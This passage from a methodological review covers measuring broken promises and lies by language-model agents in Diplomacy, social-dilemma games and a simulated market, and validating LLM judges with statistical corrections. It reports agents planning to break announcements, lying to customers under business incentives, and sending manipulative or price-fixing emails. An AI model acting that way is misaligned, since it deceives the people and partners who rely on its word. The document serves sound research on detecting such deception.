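The judges did not generally favour models from their own family, and the GPT judges were harsher on theirs. The paper calls these effects small, which is fair for the ranking, since removing every same-family score moved no model by more than two places. The description fits the lie rates less well, because the rates reported for the Grok models are in the single digits or low double digits, and a difference of 7.8 would be a large share of them.

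The comparison also can't detect an error that all eight judges make, because it measures each judge against the others. In a separate check, the correlation with two human annotators' lie counts was 0.76 for GPT-5 but below 0.25 for three of the other judges. The researchers used GPT-5 alone instead of a vote, which makes sense given how little panels gain over their best member.

### Crossing players with judges

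No study has yet had several model families play a game and then judge which promises the players broke. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* has nine player models but only one judge, GPT-5.1, which rates only how aware players were of breaking their word. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* had several judges regrade three player models, but the published comparison averages over the players, which would hide any family effect. *Lies We Can See* compared a Qwen judge with human labels on games played by GPT-4.1-mini and by Qwen. The judge did no better on its own family, but the test included only two Qwen games. *PieArena* is the closest to such a study, but it counts lies rather than broken promises and has no outside reference for most of its transcripts.

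The missing experiment could use four model families, each as both player and judge. Researchers would collect 100 broken and 100 kept promises from each family, with reference labels from a program or from experts who know the rules. All four judges would then label all 800 promises. The main result would be how often each judge labels a broken promise as kept.

A high miss rate on a judge's own model family isn't enough to show a shared blind spot, because the judge may be lenient with every family or that family's promises may be hard to label. Suppose the Claude judge misses 30% of Claude's broken promises and the other judges miss 20% of the same ones. On the other families' broken promises, the Claude judge misses 18% and the other judges miss 16%. The own-family effect is then (30 − 20) − (18 − 16), or 8 percentage points. If judges missed about a fifth of broken promises overall,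 the average effect across the four families would have a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus five points.

The researchers could separate the two explanations for such an effect by having an unrelated model reword every message without changing what it promises, then running the judges again. If the effect disappeared, the judges were probably responding to a familiar style. If it remained, a shared misreading would be more likely, and the researchers could look for it by sorting the missed promises by type, such as useless supports, confused provinces and ambiguous phrases. They should also use the reference labels to find promises that all four judges miss, because these would not show up as an own-family effect.

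## When can a program check the promise instead?

To label a broken promise, a judge has to find the promise, match it to an order and compare the two. Once the promise is in the same form as the order, a few lines of code can check whether the player submitted the promised order. Finding the promise is much harder to automate. A program can do it only if the game makes players state their promises in a fixed format, and that limits what they can promise.

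| How players make promises | Who finds the promise | Who matches it to an action | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pick an action from a list | Program | Program | Program |
| They write freely about specific actions | Language model | Language model and program | Program |
| They write freely about loyalty or goodwill | Judge or person | Judge or person | Judge or person |

### Promises assigned by the researchers

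*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* used six one-shot games, three with two possible actions and three in which players choose a number from 0 to 5. Each model was told in the prompt what it had "publicly announced", rather than making its own promise. The prompt also gave the other players' announcements, then asked for the model's actual choice. The researchers ran every situation five times and took the most common answer. The nine models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

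These verdicts contain almost no labelling error, but they are easy to misread without a chance baseline. Each model faced every possible announcement equally often, so a player that ignored its own announcements would break 50% of its promises in the two-action games and 83% (five in six) in the others, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini had exactly these rates in every game, so nothing in its results suggests that its announcements affected its choices. The average promise-breaking rate of 56.6% is about ten points lower than it would be if players ignored their announcements.

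Indifference can't explain some results. In the El Farol Bar game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go. In all 14 situations with three or four players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced.

A low rate of broken promises doesn't prove honesty either. In the Weakest Link game, players are paid according to the lowest effort anyone makes, but each bears the cost of their own effort. With three players, Qwen3-30B kept its promise in 35 of 36 situations. In 29 of those, a different choice would have earned it more without hurting the group. Its choices may reflect honesty, or it may just have repeated the number in the prompt.

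Assigning promises makes the comparison between models fair, because one model can't look worse just by making promises that are harder to keep. The paper also argues that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own. That is less certain, because a player that chooses its own promises can pick ones it means to keep, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise that a prompt attributes to it than one it made itself.

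### Promises the players choose

Shi and colleagues let the players make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every player wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action with a short message, and then chose what to do. The table shows the share of announcements broken when all five players were copies of the same model.

| Game | What each player chooses | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
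|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or expensive dish, with the bill shared equally | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar | To go or stay at home | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Whether to bear a cost that spares the group a larger one | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | How many fish to take from a shared lake | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Public Goods | How many tokens to put in a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
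| Weakest Link | How much effort to make | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was consistently faithful or faithless, so a rate from one game says little about how the same model would behave in another.

Players who choose what to promise can also lower their rate of broken promises without behaving any better. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude player broke its promise. In the second, only 6% did, because the players had stopped promising to order the cheap dish. The average payoff stayed at about 2.00, which is possible only if nearly everyone ordered the expensive dish in both rounds.

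A promise can be correctly labelled "broken" without anyone having been betrayed. Llama broke nearly all its promises in this game by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everybody better off. GPT-5.2 broke about as many, but its players all ordered the expensive dish.

Because these games have exact payoffs, a program can also work out who gains from a broken promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did this by assuming that the other players kept their promises. The models broke their promises in 72.9% of cases where they could gain without harming the group, but in 38.4% of cases where they could gain at the group's expense. Diplomacy has no payoff table for a single turn, so a program can't do the same calculation there.

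### Was the break planned?

Shi and colleagues also used the private plans to label broken promises as premeditated or impulsive. Their formula counts a broken promise as premeditated if the announcement differed from the plan. By this measure, about 79% of the broken promises in the table were premeditated. The share was nearly 100% for GPT-5.2 in the Diner's Dilemma but only 4.5% in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

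The formula counts slightly more cases as premeditated than the description in the text, which excludes cases where the final action matched neither the plan nor the announcement. If a player plans to catch two fish, announces four and catches one, only the formula counts this as premeditated. The difference can't affect the two-action games, because a player that acts against its announcement has only one other choice.

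A more serious problem is that players could hear others' announcements after writing their plan but before making their own announcement. A player might plan to order the cheap dish, sincerely change their mind after hearing the others and announce the expensive one, then switch back to the cheap one. This would count as premeditated under both versions of the definition.

The prompts may also have encouraged planned deception. In the planning prompt, the player had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which suggests that the two might differ. The final prompt then included a reminder of the player's private plan. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plans are self-reports and may not reflect what drove the choice. The program can therefore determine much more reliably whether a player broke a promise than whether it planned to.

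### What a fixed format leaves out

Every announcement in these games concerns one action in the current round. If a player announces the cheap dish and adds "as long as everyone else does", the program reads only the word "cheap". It would mark the promise as broken even if the player switched because the others had announced the expensive dish.

Even when announcements have a fixed format, players may not all treat them as promises. When one Llama player announced first in a group with four Claude players, it earned an average of 0.02 per round in the Diner's Dilemma, while the Claude players earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama relied on announcements that Claude treated as cheap talk.

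Researchers could ask Diplomacy players to enter each promised order in a form alongside their messages. This would make checking simple, but players who know their promises are on record may make fewer of them. Much of the bargaining also consists of hints that nobody would enter in a form.

### When a model finds the promise

If players write freely, a language model can find the promise and a program can check whether it was kept. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied freely written messages in a simulated market. In each of 20 runs, language models managed competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They could send one another emails, money and products.

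Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped by a program that checked factual claims, labelled 12.6% of the 2,583 emails "misaligned", meaning that they contained a threat, manipulation, a false factual claim or an attempt to coordinate retail prices. Breaking a promise wasn't a criterion. The researchers separately checked 525 promises to send money or products against the simulator's records. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

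| Email containing the promise | Carried out | Not carried out | Total | Share carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 33 | 25 | 58 | 56.9% |
| Neutral | 147 | 320 | 467 | 31.5% |
| Total | 180 | 345 | 525 | 34.3% |

Agents carried out promises in misaligned emails more often than those in neutral ones. This held for all four models that made at least five promises of each kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, carried out 83% of its promises in misaligned emails and 29% of those in neutral ones.

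If a researcher without access to the simulator had used the "misaligned" label to guess which promises went unfulfilled, precision would have been 0.43 (25 of 58), compared with 0.66 for picking promises at random. Recall would have been 0.07 and kappa about −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

Suspicious language in a message is a poor stand-in for promise-breaking, which depends on what the sender does afterwards. In one example from the study's labelling guide, a seller offers 20 cans to a rival with an empty machine, at three times what the seller paid, and claims that this is the rival's only way to restock in time. The guide classes this as manipulation, but the seller has an incentive to deliver because the sale is profitable. Conversely, a Diplomacy player planning an attack has an incentive to send friendly, unremarkable messages.

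However, the 345 unfulfilled promises aren't necessarily betrayals. The study counted offers as promises, and a player who offers to sell cans breaks no promise if nobody wants them. Neutral emails may have contained more offers that nobody accepted, which could explain much of the gap. The paper also doesn't report how the researchers identified the promises or how long they allowed for a transfer. The figures don't support using suspicious language as a substitute, but they can't show how often the agents broke their word.

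The study divides the work better when it checks factual claims. Claude extracted claims such as "I paid you $50" and recorded who did what to whom. A program then compared these details with the simulator's logs and returned "true", "false" or "insufficient data". In a small audit, 40 of 46 claims were correct.

Li and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Comparing the three judges in pairs produced 472 disagreements about flagged emails. In 339 of them, one judge failed to extract a claim that the other found. The program gave different verdicts on comparable claims in only two. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore came from how the judges read the emails.

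The same weakness limited the 2024 Diplomacy detector. Today's language models should extract promises better than its parser did, but researchers still need to test them on the messages they plan to label.

### A procedure for Diplomacy

The following procedure combines a language model with a program. It is a sketch, and researchers would need to test it before relying on its results.

1. The language model reads the messages between two players, but not their orders. It quotes each promise and fills in the unit, action, place and turn, along with any condition. It may use earlier messages to work out what "yes" or "there" means. If a field is still missing, the verdict is "undetermined".
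2. The model looks for later messages, sent before the orders were due, that change or withdraw the promise. The program uses the latest version, or records the promise as "withdrawn".
3. The program turns the fields into an order and checks whether the rules allow it from the current position. If they don't, the verdict is "impossible".
4. The program looks for that order among the ones the speaker submitted. If it is there, the verdict is "kept", and otherwise "broken". For a promise to avoid something, the program looks for a forbidden order instead.

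Hiding the orders from the language model prevents it from interpreting a vague message to fit what the player did. The program would also catch a support order for a unit that was meant to move, even if both the player and the language model had misunderstood the rule.

In an invented autumn turn, Austria has armies in Serbia, Vienna and Budapest. It sends three messages to Russia.

| Austria's message | Fields | Relevant order | Verdict |
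|---|---|---|---|
| "Serbia will support your army from Rumania into Bulgaria this autumn." | Army in Serbia, support for Rumania to Bulgaria, this autumn | A Ser S A Rum–Bul | **Kept** |
| "I'll stay out of Galicia this autumn." | Any Austrian unit, no move to Galicia, this autumn | A Vie–Gal | **Broken** |
| "I'll watch your back." | No unit, action, place or turn | A Bud holds | **Undetermined** |

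The first promise passes the rules check because an army in Serbia could itself move to Bulgaria. The second doesn't need to name a unit, because "I'll stay out" covers all of Austria's units. The third has nothing for a program to compare.

Now suppose a Turkish army in Greece attacks Serbia and cuts Austria's support, so Russia fails to take Bulgaria from the Turkish army there. Russia also sends an army from Warsaw to Galicia, where it meets Austria's army from Vienna, and both fall back. Every unit ends the turn where it started. A judge that looked only at the map would conclude that Russia got no help in Bulgaria and that Austria stayed out of Galicia, so it would get the first two verdicts backwards.

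The program therefore needs the orders as the players wrote them, before the game software replaces any invalid ones. It also needs orders from the other phases of the game, because an army forced out of its province may retreat into Galicia, and a player who promised not to build a fleet may build one in winter.

Some promises are about results, such as Austria's "You'll have Bulgaria by winter". Austria can't guarantee this, and its orders show only whether it tried. Unless the messages specify how Austria would help, the program should return "undetermined".

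Researchers also have to decide how strictly an order must match a promise. If Austria promises that its army will stay in Vienna, an order to hold keeps the promise, but so does an order to support another unit while staying there. This decision still requires judgement, but researchers can make it once, publish it and apply it to every player.

### The price of "undetermined"

Many promises will lack a field because players rarely write out every detail. Earlier messages will supply only some of the missing details.

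Suppose a game contains 40 promises. The program can label 24 of them and finds that players broke six, a rate of 25%. Depending on the other 16, the true rate could be from 15% (6 of 40) to 55% (22 of 40). A study should report the number of undetermined promises for each model. Otherwise, a model that hedges most of its promises could look reliable because it kept the few it stated clearly.

### Promises of loyalty

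A language-model judge or a person still has to interpret "I'll watch your back". Austria might have meant that it would support Russia's armies, leave them alone or pass on warnings about Turkey. What Russia could reasonably expect depends on the rest of their conversation.

A program can list every order in which Austria attacked Russia or supported an attack on it. Such an order would break the promise on almost any reading, unless the two players had arranged it. Allies sometimes send units to the same province on purpose, so that both fall back and the province stays empty. But a turn without an attack doesn't show that Austria kept its promise, because Austria may have done nothing while Turkey attacked Russia.

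Promises of loyalty also have no obvious due date. If Austria stays loyal for nine turns and attacks in the tenth, a researcher could count one broken promise, for a betrayal rate of 100%, or one broken promise and nine kept ones, for a rate of 10%. Counting each alliance once and reporting how long it lasted would avoid this problem and keep a long alliance from outweighing dozens of specific promises about moves.

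## How should a pipeline be validated, and how far can its errors move a betrayal rate?

Most pipelines still rely on a language model for at least one step, so researchers have to measure how often it is wrong on their own transcripts before they report a rate. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* describes such a test in detail. It covers lies told by customer-service agents, but researchers could use the same design for broken promises.

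### A judge that had to pass a test

The agents had a business incentive to deny customers things they were owed, such as a refund to their card. GPT-5.1 read each conversation and filled in twelve fields, including whether the agent made a false claim and the exact words of that claim. A program then used fixed rules to turn the fields into labels, and counted a lie only if the quoted words appeared in one of the agent's messages.

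A Diplomacy pipeline could require the exact words of each promise in the same way and confirm that France sent them. This would catch invented promises and promises attributed to the wrong player, but not friendly remarks that the judge quotes correctly and mistakes for promises.

The researchers chose the judge by comparing five candidates with human labels on 60 conversations. Two annotators labelled the conversations independently, without seeing any judge's labels, and then settled their disagreements. The researchers used 30 conversations while developing the prompt. The annotators labelled the other 30, the held-out set, only after the prompt was final. Each candidate then labelled both sets three times. To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on each set, and no more than 15% of the lies it reported could contradict the human labels.

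| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, held-out set | Kappa, both | Reported lies that people rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 11.0% | No |

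The researchers also tested individual fields. The judge's answers about pressure and urgency differed from the human labels in about a third of early cases, so the researchers kept that field for inspection but removed it from the verdict rules. Few studies report dropping a label because it failed a check.

### What 30 items cannot show

The published kappas are consistent with two sets of 21 lies and 9 honest conversations each, which lets us infer most of the judges' mistakes. Gemini made five, all on the development set. GPT-5.1 made four in two of its runs and five in the third, split between the sets. The two judges were about equally accurate, but Gemini failed because its mistakes were all in one set. One more correct verdict on that set would have raised its kappa to at least 0.70, and it would have passed.

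Nine held-out honest conversations are also too few to measure specificity well. GPT-5.1 wrongly reported a lie in two of them, so its specificity was 0.78 (95% confidence interval about 0.45 to 0.94). The 15% limit applies to the share of reported lies that were wrong, which stays low when most of the sample is lies, so it doesn't guard against low specificity.

The judge probably did better in the main study. When the agents had no incentive to mislead, it reported lies in at most 2.1% of conversations for any model, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been higher than that. The honest conversations in the validation sets may have been harder to judge, since some came from agents under pressure to steer customers away from what they were owed. In the Diplomacy game where players broke 10 of 40 promises, a judge that caught every broken promise would report a betrayal rate of 27% if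 its false-alarm rate were 2.1%, and 42% if it were 22%. Researchers need to know the false-alarm rate on the kind of transcript they are studying.

Passing the test didn't guarantee lie rates close to GPT-5.1's either. The researchers had the other judges relabel stored conversations from three open models. Claude Haiku, which had passed, produced lie rates that differed from GPT-5.1's by 6.8 percentage points on average and by up to 16.2. Gemini, which had failed, differed by only 3.4. Part of Haiku's difference came from unreadable output, which the program counted as "no lie". Excluding those cases reduced the average difference to 5.4 points. A promise pipeline should therefore record unreadable answers as missing, not as kept promises.

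The paper also doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed before settling their differences, so we can't tell how hard the conversations were to label. And 60 conversations, if spread evenly over 18 player models, would be about three per model, far too few to show whether the judge made more mistakes on some models than on others.

### A procedure for broken promises

The following procedure keeps the strengths of that test and fills the gaps.

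1. Write the rubric first. Coders should practise on a few games and settle how to treat conditional promises, impossible promises, late withdrawals and a bare "yes". They should then freeze the rubric and the judge's prompt before anyone opens the test games. Splitting the data by game matters, because promises from one game share players, plans and phrases.
2. Draw the test games at random from the data that the published rate will describe, and include every player model.
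3. Test promise-finding. Two coders read whole conversations, mark every promise and record how often they agree. The researchers then compare the judge's list with theirs. Coders who see only the messages the judge picked out can't find the promises it missed.
4. Test promise-keeping separately. Give the judge the promises that the coders found, so that a mistake in finding a promise doesn't affect the score for verdicts. The coders should check promises the judge labelled kept as well as those it labelled broken.
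5. Hide the names of the player models and the judge's labels from the coders. Country names are enough to follow a game. A coder may still recognise a model's style, but won't know for certain.
6. Report the coders' agreement before discussion, and the full table of correct and incorrect verdicts for each player model, with counts. Undetermined promises and unreadable outputs should have their own rows.
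7. Choose the pass mark in advance, based on the differences the study is meant to detect. A kappa of 0.70 may be good enough to tell 20% from 60%, but not 35% from 40%.
8. Record the exact version of the judge and repeat the test when it changes. The human labels can be reused for a new judge, so this costs little. A new player model needs new human labels, because it may phrase its promises differently.

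Checking the promises a judge did not flag as broken can take a lot of time when few of them are broken. Researchers can save effort by coding a larger share of the flagged promises, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. For example, if a judge flags 200 of 1,000 promises, coders could check 100 of the flagged promises and 100 of the 800 unflagged ones.

| | Coders: broken | Coders: kept |
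|---|---|---|
| 100 flagged promises | 70 | 30 |
| 100 unflagged promises | 5 | 95 |

Each flagged promise in the sample represents two in the data and each unflagged one represents eight, so the table's counts need weighting before recall and specificity are calculated. The weighted counts are 140 flagged and 40 unflagged broken promises, which give a recall of 0.78, and 760 correctly unflagged promises and 60 false alarms, which give a specificity of 0.93. The unweighted counts would wrongly give a recall of 0.93 (70 of 75) and a specificity of 0.76 (95 of 125). The true betrayal rate is 18%, slightly below the judge's 20%.

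### Correcting the rate

Once researchers know a judge's recall and specificity, they can estimate how far its errors have moved the rate. A judge flags some of the truly broken promises and, by mistake, some of the kept ones:

observed rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

False alarms can raise the rate by at most 1 − specificity, and misses can lower it by at most 1 − recall. Solving for the true rate gives

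true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and provides a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

The resource-sharing game shows what the correction can do. Gemini flagged abandoned agreements in 17.1% of the 2,880 rounds. The error table reconstructed from 40 human-coded rounds gives a recall of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.906. The corrected rate is

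(0.171 + 0.906 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.906 − 1) = 0.077 / 0.656, or about 11.7%

This is still a share of rounds rather than of promises, but it suggests that almost a third of the published figure came from judge errors. However, 40 rounds are too few for a reliable estimate. The judge raised three false alarms in the 32 rounds where people saw no abandoned agreement. The corrected rate would have been 15.8% with two false alarms and 7.3% with four. The interval from Lee and colleagues runs from 0% to about 26%, so the published 17.1% could be too high, too low or right. Over 90% of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so coding more abandoned agreements would hardly reduce it. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 40 rounds came from only ten games.

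The correction also depends on several assumptions:

- The judge has the same recall and specificity in the full data as in the coded sample. A sample with more obvious betrayals than the full data would make recall look too high.
- The human labels are right. If the coders missed some broken promises that the judge found, the correction will count those as false alarms and lower the rate too far.
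- The judge does better than chance, so that recall and specificity add up to more than 1. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every error. For the Llama judge that flagged nearly half of all Diplomacy messages, that number was about 0.10.
- The judge is looking at the right promises. Recall and specificity for the verdicts don't reflect promises that the judge never counted, so the formula can't correct for them.

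### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

A different method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the rate without using recall or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. People code a random sample, and researchers use the judge's labels on the rest of the data to adjust the human result:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's rate in all the data − judge's rate in the sample)

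In the simplest version, *w* is 1. In the resource game, people found abandoned agreements in 20.0% of the coded rounds and the judge found them in 22.5%, so the estimate is 20.0 + (17.1 − 22.5), or 14.6%. A later version, PPI++, chooses *w* to make the estimate as precise as possible. The weight would be close to 1 for a perfect judge and close to 0 for a useless one. Here the best weight is about 0.60, which gives an estimate of 16.7%.

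The table compares the estimates that these methods give for the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 17.1% | 16% to 19% |
| 40 human labels only | 20.0% | 10% to 35% |
| Correction formula | 11.7% | 0% to 26% |
| Prediction-powered inference, *w* = 1 | 14.6% | 4% to 26% |
| PPI++ | 16.7% | 7% to 26% |

The first interval is narrow only because it leaves out the judge's mistakes. The others overlap so much that the differences between their estimates mean little. PPI++ has the narrowest of these overlapping intervals, but it needs a random sample. If the researchers had chosen rounds with more conflict than usual, PPI++ could be biased. The correction formula could still be right, provided that choice didn't affect the judge's recall and specificity. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason.

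Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, prefers PPI++ in most cases because it works better with a poor judge. As the judge's recall and specificity approach chance level, PPI++ shifts weight from the judge to the human labels, while the correction formula becomes unstable.

Prediction-powered inference can also account for promises the judge missed if coders label whole conversations. Suppose a judge is run on 1,000 conversations, each between two players in one turn, and labels 1,200 promises, 420 of them (35%) as broken. Coders read a random 100 of these conversations.

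| | Promises | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, all 1,000 conversations | 1,200 | 420 |
| Judge, sample of 100 | 118 | 40 |
| Coders, same sample | 150 | 38 |
| Corrected total for all 1,000 | 1,520 | 400 |

The judge missed 32 promises in the sample, so it probably missed about 320 in all. It also reported two too many broken promises in the sample, or about 20 in all. The corrected betrayal rate is 400 of 1,520, or 26%. The judge's verdicts needed little correction overall, and most of the nine-point drop came from adding the missed promises.

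Researchers have applied these methods to model judges mainly in general AI evaluation. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the problem as combining a small human sample, which is imprecise, with a large set of judge labels, which is biased. Fiedler reports that the paper found PPI++ more efficient than the correction formula for yes-or-no labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites six papers from 2025 and 2026 that combine judges with human feedback, and extends the approach to rankings in which earlier human answers determine which models people compare next. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats for evaluations with small samples. None of the studies of promises in games discussed so far uses prediction-powered inference.

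### When errors reverse a ranking

If a judge has the same recall and specificity for every player model, its errors shrink the gaps between models but leave the ranking intact:

observed gap = true gap × (recall + specificity − 1)

With the resource-game judge's error rates, a published gap of 16 points would mean a true gap of about 24. If the error rates differ between players, they can reverse the gap. For example, a judge might miss many of Player A's broken promises because A phrases promises as friendly hints, but readily label the blunter Player B's promises as broken just because an order doesn't match B's exact words.

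| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| True betrayal rate | 30% | 25% |
| Judge's recall | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Rate the judge reports | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Corrected with each player's own error rates | 30% | 25% |

Player A breaks more promises than the other player but looks more reliable. Correcting both players' rates with the judge's average error rates widens this false gap from 8.5 to 12.6 points.

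Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two judges decided whether answers to exam questions were correct, and Fiedler compared their verdicts with the answer key. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows each method's estimate of this gap, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
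|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The first two methods put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. Using separate error rates avoided that false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead. Both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's, which was a clear warning sign. For Gemma 3, recall plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other.

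Even when a check of the error rates finds no problem, the corrected result can still mislead. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied, with a true gap of 0.3 points, and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judges assessed them. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero. PPI++ estimated gaps of less than one point. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim when the error rates look bad, rather than picking the method with the most favourable result.

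Unequal judge errors alone could produce the widest gap in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, which is between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi-K2. Suppose both models broke 40% of their promises. If the judge had a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 for Gemini, and 0.95 and 0.78 for Kimi, the measured betrayal rates would be about 35% and 51%, almost exactly the published averages. Such a large difference in specificity seems unlikely, but nobody has measured the judge's error rates for either model, so the published results don't rule it out.

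### How many promises people need to code

The table gives the approximate number of randomly chosen promises that people would have to code to estimate one model's betrayal rate to within five percentage points. This number depends on the method, the judge and the true rate. The estimates apply if judge labels are plentiful and the judge's recall and specificity match those measured in the resource game.

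| Method | True rate of 12% | True rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 350 | 450 |
| Human labels only | 160 | 370 |
| PPI++ | 110 | 200 |

With this judge, the correction formula needs more human labels than ignoring the judge would, because estimating the judge's error rates adds more uncertainty than the judge's extra labels remove. The formula is more useful when researchers already know those error rates from earlier work and have good reason to believe they still apply. PPI++ reduces the human labelling by roughly a third at the lower rate and almost half at the higher one, and a better judge would save more.

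These figures also assume that the promises are independent, but promises from the same game tend to be alike. If coders label *k* promises from each game and the correlation between them is *c*, they need 1 + (*k* − 1) × *c* times as many promises. With ten promises per game and a correlation of 0.1, they need 1.9 times as many, so 200 becomes 380. With two promises per game, they need only 1.1 times as many, or 220, but they have to learn the situation in more games.

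Comparing two models takes more labels, because both rates are uncertain. Estimating a gap to within five points requires twice as many promises per model as the table shows. Detecting a large gap takes less precision. At a true rate of about 40%, PPI++ could estimate a gap to within ten points with 100 coded promises per model, if the judge were as good as the one in the resource game and the promises came from different games. The four models in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark would then require 400 coded promises in total, enough to show whether a gap as large as 16 points was real.
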